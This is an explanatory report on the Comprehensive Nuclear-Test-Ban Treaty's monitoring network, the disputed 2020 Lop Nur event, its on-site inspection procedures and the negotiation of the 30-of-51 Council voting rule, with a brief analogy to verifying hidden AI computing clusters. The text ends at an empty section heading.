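# Remote detection as a trigger for on-site inspection: the test-ban treaty and suspected AI clusters

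## The test-ban treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions everywhere, whether military or peaceful. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Meanwhile the CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, has built most of the worldwide sensor network that the treaty calls for. It also trains the inspectors who would visit the site of a suspected test if the treaty took effect.

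### What the treaty bans and who must ratify it

Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996, unofficial copy), a state that joins promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, to prevent such explosions wherever it has jurisdiction or control, and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's. The ban has no lower limit. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the negotiating states all understood a nuclear explosion to be one that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Even a tiny explosion of this kind breaks the rule, and this causes most of the difficulty with verification, since no sensor can detect explosions of every size.

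The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, so any one of them can keep it from entering into force. The annex lists every member of the Conference on Disarmament (the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty) that took part in the 1996 session and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore includes Peru, Viet Nam and Zaire as well as the nuclear powers.

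By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, the latest being Tonga in July. The missing nine, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them, fall into three groups:

- The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not even signed.
- Russia ratified and then took its ratification back.

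Russia ratified the treaty on 30 June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023 (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Moscow wanted the same legal status as the United States, which had announced during Donald Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification. (The article's count of 36 ratifications among the 44 includes Russia's; without it there are 35.) Russia remains a signatory, and its practical cooperation seems to have continued. In Черненко's 2026 interview for Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, CTBTO Executive Secretary Robert Floyd said that Russia still operates the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna.

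The treaty's supporters argue that it works even though it has not entered into force. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before 1996, or about one every nine days, and have announced fewer than a dozen since. The last confirmed test was in North Korea on 3 September 2017, and no gap since 1945 has been longer, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). Floyd credits verification for the change, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. The Soviet Union's last test was in 1990, and the United States has kept a voluntary moratorium since 1992, so two of the biggest testers had stopped before the treaty opened for signature.

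### Four kinds of sensor

Until the treaty enters into force, the CTBTO is formally a Preparatory Commission. Its two jobs are to prepare the verification system and to persuade the remaining states to ratify. Most of its money and staff go to the first. The main part of the verification system is the International Monitoring System, a planned network of 337 facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories) in 89 countries that uses four technologies.

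Seismic stations record vibrations that travel through the ground and matter most for detecting underground tests. Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, where it travels so far that eleven stations are enough for the whole planet. Infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for people to hear, such as those from an explosion in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and the plan calls for forty of them to also detect radioactive noble gases, chiefly xenon. The table gives figures for 31 December 2025 from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

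| Type of station | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic (data sent continuously) | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic (data sent on request) | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| All stations | 321 | 293 |

Including 14 laboratories, 307 of the network's 337 facilities are certified, or about 91 percent. Work on 13 stations has not begun. The noble gas equipment is further behind, with 26 of 40 systems certified. Aging equipment is also a growing concern, because the CTBTO has postponed replacing much of its major equipment and its member states are still discussing how to pay for the next round of replacements.

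The host states own and operate the stations, including an infrasound station in China that was certified in 2025. All the data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes them and gives every member state both the raw and processed versions. A small country with no satellites or seismologists of its own therefore starts from the same data as a large one.

### What the 500-tonne figure means

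The yield of a nuclear explosion is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The negotiators wanted a network that could detect a 1,000-tonne explosion anywhere in the world. Floyd now puts the detection threshold at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He expects it to fall further but told Chernenko that it will never get near zero, because the system was not built for that.

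Floyd's public wording has become more careful. In October 2025, just after Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, Floyd (2025) said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Four months later the 500-tonne qualification was in every statement. Part of the confusion comes from the word "detect". The stations register events far smaller than 500 tonnes, but they cannot identify events below that level with confidence everywhere in the world.

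The detection threshold also varies across the globe, especially inside continents, according to the abstract of *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, a preprint on detecting very weak seismic events. It can be much lower at old test sites, because analysts have recordings of past explosions there and can search new data for the same pattern. Liang cites a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who put the threshold for this method at a few tonnes or less.

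A determined cheat can make a test harder to detect by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, in which the best result on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, while the expected factor in hard rock was 20 to 40. A 300-tonne test in hard rock would then look like one of 7.5 to 15 tonnes. However, the tester cannot be sure of getting that reduction, and the report treated this uncertainty as a serious technical obstacle.

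### Why a signal may not settle the case

When several stations pick up a tremor, analysts can locate it from the arrival times. The shape of the signal then helps them distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves, whereas an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault and produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. This works very well for a large event recorded by many stations, but may not for a faint one. Even a clear signal of an explosion does not show that it was nuclear, because dynamite in a mine also pushes rock outward.

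Radioactivity shows that an explosion was nuclear, but an underground test may release too little for a distant station to measure. The rock can trap all the radioactive particles. Noble gases escape more easily because they do not bind chemically, but they may seep out late, or in traces that the wind dilutes until they are undetectable. An analyst may therefore locate an explosion accurately and still be unable to prove that it was nuclear.

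Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the Conference on Disarmament that the monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone", and that the treaty's other tools exist for disputed claims and for explosions too small for the network to detect. States can ask each other for explanations and take voluntary measures to build confidence. The last resort is an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches the ground to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place.

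States may also submit evidence from their own monitoring tools, such as satellites and national seismic stations, which are known as "national technical means". The treaty allows their use as long as it respects international law and the sovereignty of other states, and it forbids interference with them. The International Monitoring System has no satellites, so satellite images enter the system only this way. The parties have promised to look into adding satellite monitoring, which would take a formal amendment. All states therefore share the seismic, acoustic and radiological evidence, but satellite evidence is held by the governments that can collect or buy it.

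### The 2020 event at Lop Nur

No state can request an on-site inspection today, because the Executive Council, which would receive the request, does not exist. The Council would have 51 elected member states, which would vote on whether an inspection proceeds. The treaty's parties have to elect it at a conference that first meets after the treaty enters into force. A dispute that began in February 2026 shows the practical effect.

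On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide it, and had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 09:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75, a very small tremor. A station in Kazakhstan detected the signal, and Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23, part of the international network. Yeaw said the source was some 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". China called the accusation groundless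 and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

On the day of the accusation, Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. In a second statement, on 17 February, Floyd (2026) reported "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", far below the 500-tonne level, whose cause nobody could assess with confidence from those data alone. The statements are compatible, because a signal too weak to classify cannot be matched to a nuclear explosion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that on 11 February, before the second statement came out, its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the first as full proof that the American claim was baseless. The data support neither that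 conclusion nor Yeaw's certainty.

Outside experts could not settle the question either. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves compared with shear waves, as one would expect from an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge, and Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR (2026) that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence". *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also reported nothing conclusive in either direction.

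Inspections are meant for cases like this, but neither government could request one because the treaty is not in force. If it were, both the United States and China would be parties, since both are on the list of 44, and Washington could have asked the Council to send a team to Lop Nur. It would have had to ask soon after the event. The short-lived gases that are the best evidence of a recent nuclear explosion would have decayed by the time the accusation became public, more than five years later.

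The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. The computing clusters that train the largest AI models use a lot of electricity and fill large buildings, which outsiders can observe from a distance. Some researchers propose international agreements to limit such clusters. If a government suspected another of hiding one, the signal it had detected would have several possible explanations, and it could not go and look unless the agreement provided for inspections.

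## How a state asks for an inspection and what inspectors may do

Article IV of the treaty covers the request for an inspection, the decision and the duties of the states involved. Part II of the Protocol, a set of detailed rules attached to the treaty, covers the work on the ground. No signal, however suspicious, triggers an inspection automatically. A member state must request one, and the Executive Council must approve it before inspectors travel.

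The staff in Vienna cannot request an inspection. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), the International Data Centre screens every event it locates, so that states can set aside those that look natural or like non-nuclear human activity. It gives each event a numerical measure of how well it fits the screening criteria, but leaves the final judgement to the member states. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013), a paper by the CTBTO's legal staff, reports that some governments worried during the negotiations that they lacked the experts to make that judgement. The negotiators responded by having the Data Centre help any state free of charge. It can run a state's own screening criteria on the data, carry out special studies, or help identify the source of a particular event.

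### Asking for an explanation first

The treaty encourages a state that suspects a violation to try "whenever possible" to clear the matter up by asking questions first. The state can request an inspection without doing so, but it must explain why in its request. The United States saw consultation as a relatively cheap and non-confrontational way to settle a concern, according to *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty written from the American side and hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

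A state that suspects a violation can question the other government directly, and that government must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, for any relevant information the Secretariat holds. More formally, it can send its question through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward it. The other state then has 48 hours to reply, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the reply on. If the answer is inadequate, the state that asked can have the Council seek a further one, and after that it can call a Council meeting. The Council must inform all member states of the question and the answer.

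Many innocent signals would probably go no further than this stage. A mining company's records, for example, could show that a tremor came from blasting. To make such explanations easier, the Protocol asks states to give voluntary notice of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more.

Asking for clarification first can delay an inspection. One round of questions through the Council can take four days, enough time for about two-fifths of the xenon-133 to decay, a gas inspectors would look for at a suspected test site. A government that expects an honest answer has good reason to ask first, but one that expects a lie may prefer to request an inspection at once, since the Director-General will then ask for an explanation anyway.

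### What counts as grounds for a request

Any member state may request an inspection on the territory of any other member, in any other place under a member's jurisdiction or control, or in an area that belongs to no state, such as the high seas. According to FAS, the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gives no right to request inspections in areas outside national control. The test-ban negotiators added this right because a state might carry out a test at sea.

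Inspectors may only clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and gather facts that help to identify who was responsible. They may not use an inspection as a general search for weapons work, and under the treaty states must refrain from unfounded or abusive inspection requests.

Under paragraph 37 of Article IV, a request may rely on data from the International Monitoring System, "any relevant technical information" from national technical means, or both. A state could therefore base a request on satellite images alone, even if the monitoring system had recorded nothing. The word "technical" probably excludes a request based only on a defector's story, though a government could use such a story to decide where to point its satellites.

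According to the American account given by FAS, some states wanted to keep evidence from national technical means out of the treaty, and particularly out of inspection requests, because they expected the countries with the best satellites and sensors to use them selectively. The United States and several others replied that such evidence was legitimate and valuable, and all delegations eventually accepted paragraph 37. The objecting states did secure the words about respecting the sovereignty of other states. The United States holds that this phrase adds nothing, because international law already requires respect for sovereignty. A state under inspection might read it more strictly, for example if the evidence came from a sensor that another government had secretly planted on its soil.

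A ban on evidence from outside the monitoring network would have protected the states that were best at hiding tests, but admitting such evidence gives a few governments more opportunity than the rest to accuse others. Two provisions reduce this imbalance without removing it. First, a state can have the Secretariat certify one of its own monitoring stations as a "cooperating national facility", and the Data Centre can then draw on that station's data when the Council considers a request. Second, a state that requests an inspection must submit all the data it relies on, and these data go to every member state. A government with secret satellites may therefore have to choose between protecting its sources and obtaining an inspection.

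### What the request contains and how fast it moves

Paragraph 41 of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets out what a request must include:

- the estimated location and depth of the event, with the possible error
- the estimated time of the event, with the possible error
- the probable environment, for example underground or underwater
- a map of the proposed inspection area
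- the state or states to be inspected, or a note that the area is outside any state's control
- all the data behind the request
- the results of any consultation, or the reason for not consulting
- personal details of the observer, if the requesting state wants to send one.

The location matters most, because the Protocol limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres in one continuous piece, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. A circle of that size has a radius of about 18 kilometres. If the seismic data cannot locate the event that precisely, the inspectors may search the wrong ground. The requesting state also cannot name two separate suspect sites in one request. A state does not have to accept two inspections at the same time, so much of the evidence at the second site would be gone before inspectors could go there.

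The Director-General checks that the request is complete and, if something is missing, helps the requesting state correct it. This check does not cover the strength of the evidence, which the Council considers. The Secretariat starts preparing the inspection as soon as the request is complete, before the Council votes.

| Time limit | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 2 hours after the request arrives | The Director-General acknowledges receipt |
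| 6 hours after the request arrives | The Director-General sends the request to the state to be inspected |
| 24 hours after the request arrives | The Director-General sends it to all other member states |
| 72 hours after the Director-General asks for an explanation | The state to be inspected gives its explanation |
| 96 hours after the request arrives | The Executive Council decides, with 30 of its 51 votes needed for approval |
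| 6 days after the request arrives | The inspection team reaches the point of entry, such as an airport |
| 36 hours after the team's arrival | The inspected state has brought the team to the inspection area |
| 72 hours after the team's arrival | The team has started work |

Inspectors must begin work within nine days of the request. If the Director-General asks for an explanation six hours after the request, the answer may come as late as hour 78, leaving the Council only 18 hours to consider it before its 96-hour deadline. According to FAS, correcting a mistake in the request does not extend this deadline, because the 96 hours run from the original version.

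The explanation and the Council's deliberations overlap because of a compromise. Some states wanted the Council to base its decision on a report from the Director-General, written after a mandatory round of consultation and technical evaluation. Others objected that this would delay the inspectors until short-lived evidence had disappeared. Under the agreed rule, the Director-General must seek an explanation immediately and pass on whatever arrives, but the Council does not wait for a formal report. The suspected state therefore has a reason to answer quickly, since the Council might otherwise approve an inspection that a thorough reply would have made unnecessary. The requesting state can withdraw its request any time before the decision if the reply satisfies it.

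A real inspection may not be able to keep to this timetable. The treaty organisation will have no standing force of inspectors, so the Director-General must assemble a team from a list of trained staff and national experts. Each member state is supposed to name its points of entry and supply a standing clearance number for chartered aircraft in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires a clearance number, but Tabassi and colleagues note that in September 2011, more than fourteen years after that treaty took effect, 96 member states had still not given one to its secretariat. A few of these states may not need a number, but most probably had not done the paperwork.

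### Why speed matters

During the negotiations, an expert group identified three kinds of short-lived evidence: aftershocks, radioactive noble gases, and traces of human activity that someone could quickly conceal or alter. Aftershocks occur as the rock around an underground explosion settles and rubble falls into the cavity. They become steadily less frequent over the following weeks, at a rate that depends heavily on the local geology.

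The gases disappear on a more predictable schedule. Xenon-133 forms when atoms split, and argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock. Half of any amount of xenon-133 decays in about 5.25 days, which is its half-life. The half-life of argon-37 is about 35 days. For a half-life of T days, the share left after t days is 2^(−t/T), which gives the following amounts.

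| Days after the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 89% |
| 25 | 4% | 61% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 30% |

These figures are counted from the explosion, whereas the treaty's deadlines for the Director-General, the Council and the inspected state run from the request. Article IV sets no deadline for making a request. If a government spent two weeks analysing the signals before asking, and the inspectors started work nine days later, 23 days would have passed since the explosion, and about 5 percent of the xenon-133 and 63 percent of the argon-37 would remain.

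Since the rock may also hold the gas back, not finding xenon after several weeks would be weak evidence that no test took place. Inspectors can look for argon-37 for much longer, though only about 8 percent of it would remain by day 130.

### The inspection on the ground

The Director-General selects a team of no more than 40 people, unless the team is drilling. FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, the companion analysis of the Protocol, adds that nationals of the requesting and inspected states cannot serve on it, so that the team does not even appear to favour either side. A state can reject particular inspectors when it first sees the list, and it can change its mind later with 30 days' notice. After it is notified of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone named for that team. The requesting state may propose an observer. The inspected state should normally accept the observer but may refuse,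 and the inspection report records any refusal.

If the Council approves an inspection, the inspected state must admit the team, and refusing would breach the treaty. The state must also provide transport, lodging, interpreters and medical care, and the organisation later reimburses these costs. Its representatives may accompany the inspectors, watch their work and suggest changes to the plan. The team must consider those suggestions but decides for itself how to proceed.

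The inspectors start with the techniques that intrude least. During the initial period they may fix their position, measure radioactivity, take samples, listen for aftershocks and look for signs of a test, such as drilling equipment, cables and disturbed ground. Infrared and other special images can reveal vehicle tracks or changes in drainage that an inspector on foot would miss. The team has a right to one initial flight over the area to help it decide where to search, but it needs the inspected state's agreement for any more flights. It should analyse samples on the spot whenever possible. If it can show that this is impossible, it may send them to at least two designated laboratories.

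The team must submit a progress report within 25 days of the Council's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes within 72 hours to stop it. If the Council takes its full four days to decide and the team uses all the time allowed for arrival and preparation, the team has only about 20 days to search before the report is due.

If the inspection continues, the team may use more intrusive methods to look for what an explosion leaves underground:

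- Resonance seismometry measures how seismic waves near the surface vary across the search area.
- Active seismic surveys look for the explosion cavity and the damaged rock around it.
- Magnetic mapping and ground-penetrating radar help find buried objects, such as cables or drill casing.
- Gravity and electrical measurements can reveal changes in the density of the rock or in how easily fluids pass through it.

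In this period the inspected state must also let the team into buildings when the team's task requires it. The sequence was a concession to governments that feared spying. It also fits how long the evidence lasts, because the methods available early on detect aftershocks and short-lived gases, while cavities and buried metal will still be there a month later.

Most of these techniques only narrow the search. A cavity in the rock could come from mining, and buried cables have many uses. If no suspicious gas has reached the surface, the inspectors may need to drill for radioactive samples. The team can propose drilling at any time, and the Council has 72 hours to decide, again by a majority of all its members. According to Tabassi and colleagues, the samples would come from around the suspected cavity or rubble. Drilling is therefore useful only if earlier work has narrowed an area of up to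 1,000 square kilometres to a precise spot.

An inspection may last up to 60 days from the Council's approval. If the team considers more time essential, it can ask the Council to extend the limit by up to 70 days, to a maximum of 130, and must say which techniques it would use during the extension. Once the Council has allowed the inspection to continue past the progress report, the team can also recommend ending it early, and the recommendation takes effect unless two-thirds of the Council objects.

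### Managed access

An area of 1,000 square kilometres may contain army bases, weapons laboratories or private factories unrelated to the suspected test. The Protocol's rules on managed access (paragraphs 86 to 96) let the inspected state protect such places but still require it to show that it has complied with the treaty. The state can cover sensitive equipment, control entry to buildings, and limit radiation measurements and sample analysis to what the inspection needs. An instrument might show whether a relevant isotope is present without revealing everything else in the sample. The state may also keep photographs that show unrelated sensitive sites, or supply its own camera operator to take the pictures the team requests.

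A state's strongest protection is to declare restricted-access sites. Each site can cover at most four square kilometres, and all of them together at most 50. In an inspection area of the maximum size, a state could declare up to 5 percent of the ground restricted. The percentage could be higher in a smaller area, because the Protocol sets the limit in square kilometres.

A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. If the team credibly shows that it has to enter a restricted-access site, the state must admit a limited number of inspectors on terms the two sides negotiate. The treaty forbids a state from using any of these protections to conceal a violation.

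A state determined to hide a test would have a reason to negotiate slowly, because about 60 percent of the remaining xenon-133 would decay during a week of talks. Inspectors could use that time to sample gas outside the boundary and listen for aftershocks, neither of which requires entry. Their report must also describe how much access the state allowed, which could embarrass the state.

Paragraph 57 of Article IV lets the inspected state take account of its constitutional rules on private property and searches. Under the American reading given by FAS, a state would not necessarily break the treaty if those rules delayed or limited the inspectors' entry to some places. It would still have to demonstrate its compliance in other ways. This concession would probably matter much more at a privately owned data centre than at a government test site in a desert.

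### Who judges the findings

The inspection report is factual and contains no verdict. It describes what the team did and found, how well the inspected state cooperated and how much access it gave. Inspectors who disagree can have their own observations attached. The inspected state sees a draft and has 48 hours to comment and to identify information it thinks the Secretariat should not circulate. The Director-General incorporates the state's proposed changes "wherever possible", which the United States interprets as allowing him to reject misleading ones. He attaches the state's comments to the report in either case.

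The report then goes to every member state, along with laboratory results, relevant data from the monitoring network and the assessments of the requesting and inspected states. According to FAS, the Secretariat does not have to write a technical evaluation, and the report may not say whether the state has complied with the treaty. Tabassi and colleagues agree that the negotiators left it to the member states, not the organisation, to assess compliance. This gives the inspectors a better chance of staying out of politics, but it also means that governments can reach opposite conclusions from the same findings.

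After an inspection, the Executive Council must review the report and address whether a violation has occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for the inspection. If the Council thinks further action is needed, it can refer the matter to the conference of all member states. The conference can suspend a state's rights under the treaty if that state ignores a demand to correct the problem, and it can recommend collective measures against a serious violation. Either body can bring the case to the United Nations, though the Council may do so only when the matter is urgent.

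## Why an inspection needs thirty of fifty-one votes

A complete request still needs the Executive Council's approval. Paragraph 46 of Article IV, in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), requires "at least 30 affirmative votes of members of the Executive Council". Only votes in favour count, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote. If 22 of the 51 members do not vote yes, the inspection cannot go ahead.

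The Council normally decides procedural matters by a majority of all its members (26) and matters of substance by two thirds (34). Thirty votes, about 59 percent of the seats, is halfway between the two.

According to Kimball (2021), in *States Fail to Agree on CTBTO Leader*, Robert Floyd received 91 votes for CTBTO executive secretary in December 2020, with 46 against and 3 abstentions, and the chair ruled that he was one vote short of two thirds. The ruling is consistent with a count that ignores abstentions, since two thirds of the 137 votes for and against is slightly more than 91. Under that method, abstentions lower the number of votes needed. On the Executive Council, an inspection would still need 30 votes however few members voted.

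In 2020, only the 141 states that had paid their dues had full voting rights. Under a similar rule in the treaty, a state loses its vote once it owes two full years' contributions, unless the conference of member states accepts that the late payment was beyond its control. Because an inspection needs thirty yes votes, a Council member that had lost its vote would have the same effect on every request as one that voted no.

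### Which regions can carry a vote

The treaty divides the 51 seats among six regions: Africa (10); North America and Western Europe (10); Latin America and the Caribbean (9); South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East (8); Eastern Europe (7); and the Middle East and South Asia (7).

If every member from North America and Western Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Eastern Europe supported a request, it would have 26 votes. That is a majority of the Council, but the request would still need four more votes from Africa, the Middle East or Asia. No three regions can approve an inspection on their own, because the three largest have only 29 seats between them. Any three regions can therefore block one if none of their members support it. Even the three smallest, with 22 seats, would leave the others one vote short.

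In a real vote, the regions would not act as blocs. Eastern Europe includes both Poland and Russia, and another region includes Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan. A coalition led by the United States would probably lose some votes in Eastern Europe and need more than four elsewhere.

Each region must give at least a third of its seats to states it selects for their nuclear capabilities, their monitoring stations and expertise, or their contributions to the budget. One more seat per region rotates in alphabetical order, so that a state's neighbours cannot exclude it permanently. The region fills the rest by rotation or election. Members normally serve for two years.

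The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) wanted permanent seats on the Council, which might judge them, while Japan and many developing countries opposed permanent seats on principle. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* explains that the criteria for choosing members satisfied most of the states that wanted guaranteed seats, because those states were likely to rank high on expertise, facilities or money. In a dispute between two nuclear powers, both would therefore probably have seats on the Council.

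### Whether the two states in the dispute can vote

Paragraph 51 of Article IV allows the requesting state and the state to be inspected to take part in the Council's deliberations "without voting". The treaty does not specify whether this applies to states that hold Council seats. FAS interprets the paragraph as giving a hearing to states that are not on the Council, which have no vote anyway. On that reading, a Council member could still vote on its own request. The plain wording, however, covers both states whether or not they are members.

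If the requesting state and the suspected state both sit on the Council and neither may vote, the request needs 30 of the remaining 49 votes, so 20 members can block it by not voting yes. If both may vote, the requesting state supplies one yes and needs 29 from the other 49 members, so blocking the request takes 21 of them. Reading the treaty to bar both states from voting does not hurt the suspected state, because a missing vote already has the same effect as a no.

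The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the same forum negotiated a few years earlier, is clearer on this point. It bars both the requesting state and the inspected state from taking part in the Council's decision on whether to block an inspection.

### How the negotiators reached thirty

Johnson (2009), who reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of British non-governmental organisations, gives the fullest account of this dispute in *Unfinished Business*. Delegates argued over "red light" and "green light" procedures. Under a green-light rule, an inspection would start only if enough Council members voted for it. Under a red-light rule, it would start automatically unless enough members voted to stop it. Despite its name, the red-light rule is the easier one for the state asking for an inspection.

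Technical experts spent much of 1994 and 1995 on what inspectors should look for, and the political questions waited until the final year. The main positions were known by then:

- The United States wanted simple decisions and early access, so that inspectors could arrive before the evidence disappeared. France and the United Kingdom also wanted speed but were readier to compromise on the vote.
- China and Russia wanted a two-thirds vote in favour. China would have required one for each of two phases of an inspection.
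- India and Pakistan wanted a vote in favour by two thirds or three quarters, and only after a compulsory period of consultation had failed.
- Israel wanted one two-thirds vote after ten days of consultation, and it wanted the Technical Secretariat, rather than individual states, to have the main right to request inspections.

Israel usually sided with Washington, but on inspections its position was closer to China's. It feared that its neighbours would use inspection requests to gain access to sensitive sites such as its nuclear facility at Dimona.

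In February 1996 Iran submitted a complete draft treaty with a red-light rule, under which the first phase of an inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the Council voted against it. Iran also proposed a Council of 65 members, so 49 would have had to object. In return, a request could rely only on data from the International Monitoring System. The final treaty makes an inspection harder to approve but allows a wider range of evidence. An Australian draft from the same month followed a French idea and varied the voting procedure according to whether the evidence came from the International Monitoring System or only from a state's own monitoring tools. The final treaty applies one threshold to both kinds of evidence.

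Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, proposed a compromise in his draft of 28 May 1996. It had a green-light rule, under which an inspection would need the approval of a simple majority of the Council. The American delegation said it could accept this, but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China could not. He pointed out that the draft required a two-thirds majority of the Council on matters of substance, and he argued that sending inspectors into a country was a matter of substance, not procedure. Both he and the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said that parts of the inspection rules could prevent agreement on the treaty.

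France, Russia and the United Kingdom then told Washington that they could accept three fifths. The United States refused at first, and Ramaker kept the simple majority in his next text, on 28 June. Sha replied that China would be unable to sign. He insisted on direct talks with the Americans and there lowered his demand from two thirds to three fifths, knowing that the other three nuclear powers would agree. Ledogar acknowledged China's fear that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council, but did not accept that the fear was justified. The United States agreed because it did not want China to follow India out of the treaty. According to Johnson, the 30-vote rule was the only substantive change to the June text.

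The table applies the thresholds that delegations discussed to a Council of 51.

| Rule for approving an inspection | Votes needed | Missing votes that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (Ramaker's drafts) | 26 | 26 |
| The treaty's rule | 30 | 22 |
| Three fifths (China's compromise) | 31 | 21 |
| Two thirds (China's first position, Russia, Israel) | 34 | 18 |
| Three quarters (an option for India and Pakistan) | 39 | 13 |

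China had proposed three fifths, which is 30.6 of 51 votes and so would strictly require 31. The agreed threshold of 30 is one vote lower, and Johnson does not explain the rounding. It is four votes below what China first sought and four above the simple majority the United States had been prepared to accept.

*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CISAC that describes Beijing's role favourably, lists two issues on which China held out late in the talks. China was concerned that inspections could be abused, and it wanted the treaty to take effect only after every state capable of testing had joined. It got much of what it wanted on both. The second demand has hindered inspections far more than the first, because the Council cannot vote on anything until the treaty is in force.

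### The rule reverses once inspectors are in the field

A Council member that abstains on a request for an inspection counts against it, because approval takes 30 votes in favor. Once the inspection is under way, abstaining helps the inspectors, because stopping it after the team's first progress report takes 26 votes. Twenty-two reluctant governments can therefore block an inspection but are too few to end one.

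Suppose both states in the dispute are on the Council, neither may vote, and a request passes with exactly 30 votes. Even if all 19 other voting members want the inspectors to leave, they must persuade seven of the 30 to change sides. At this stage paragraph 51 does hurt the inspected state, because its own vote would count towards ending the inspection.

| Decision | What happens by default | Votes needed to change that |
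|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | No inspection | 30 in favour |
| Continue after the progress report | The inspection continues | 26 against |
| Allow drilling | No drilling | 26 in favour |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | The inspection ends | 26 in favour |
| End early, on the team's recommendation | The inspection ends | 34 against ending it |

Drilling and extensions also follow a green-light rule, but with a lower threshold than starting an inspection. A coalition that had just reached 30 votes could lose four and still approve drilling. The last rule gives the inspectors' judgement a lot of weight, since two thirds of the Council would have to vote to continue a search that the team considered finished.

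Most of the earlier proposals would have made it harder for inspectors to continue an inspection. The Australian and Iranian drafts both required a two-thirds vote for any phase after the first, as China had wanted, and in 1995 the United States had suggested that a state should have to make a new request for each phase. Under the final treaty, the team can move on to more intrusive methods without another vote in favour. Governments that worried about delay therefore got an inspection that is difficult to interrupt, in a treaty that also gave governments worried about spying a harder vote at the start.

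### Penalties for frivolous or abusive requests

To discourage misuse, the treaty has the Council consider penalties if it rejects a request or ends an inspection because the request was "frivolous or abusive". The Council can make the requesting state pay for the Secretariat's preparations. It can also temporarily suspend that state's right to request inspections or to serve on the Council.

A state does not face these penalties merely for losing the vote. A request that gets 29 votes fails, but it would be hard to call it frivolous when most of the Council supported it. An inspection that finds nothing does not prove abuse either, although the Council must still consider whether the request was abusive when it reviews the report.

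The treaty does not define "frivolous" or "abusive", and it sets no special majority for imposing the penalties. The normal rule for matters of substance would presumably apply, so 34 members would have to agree, four more than it takes to send inspectors. A government that requests an inspection in good faith but on weak evidence therefore has little to fear from the formal penalties, and the embarrassment of being wrong is probably a stronger deterrent.

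### The Chemical Weapons Convention's easier rule

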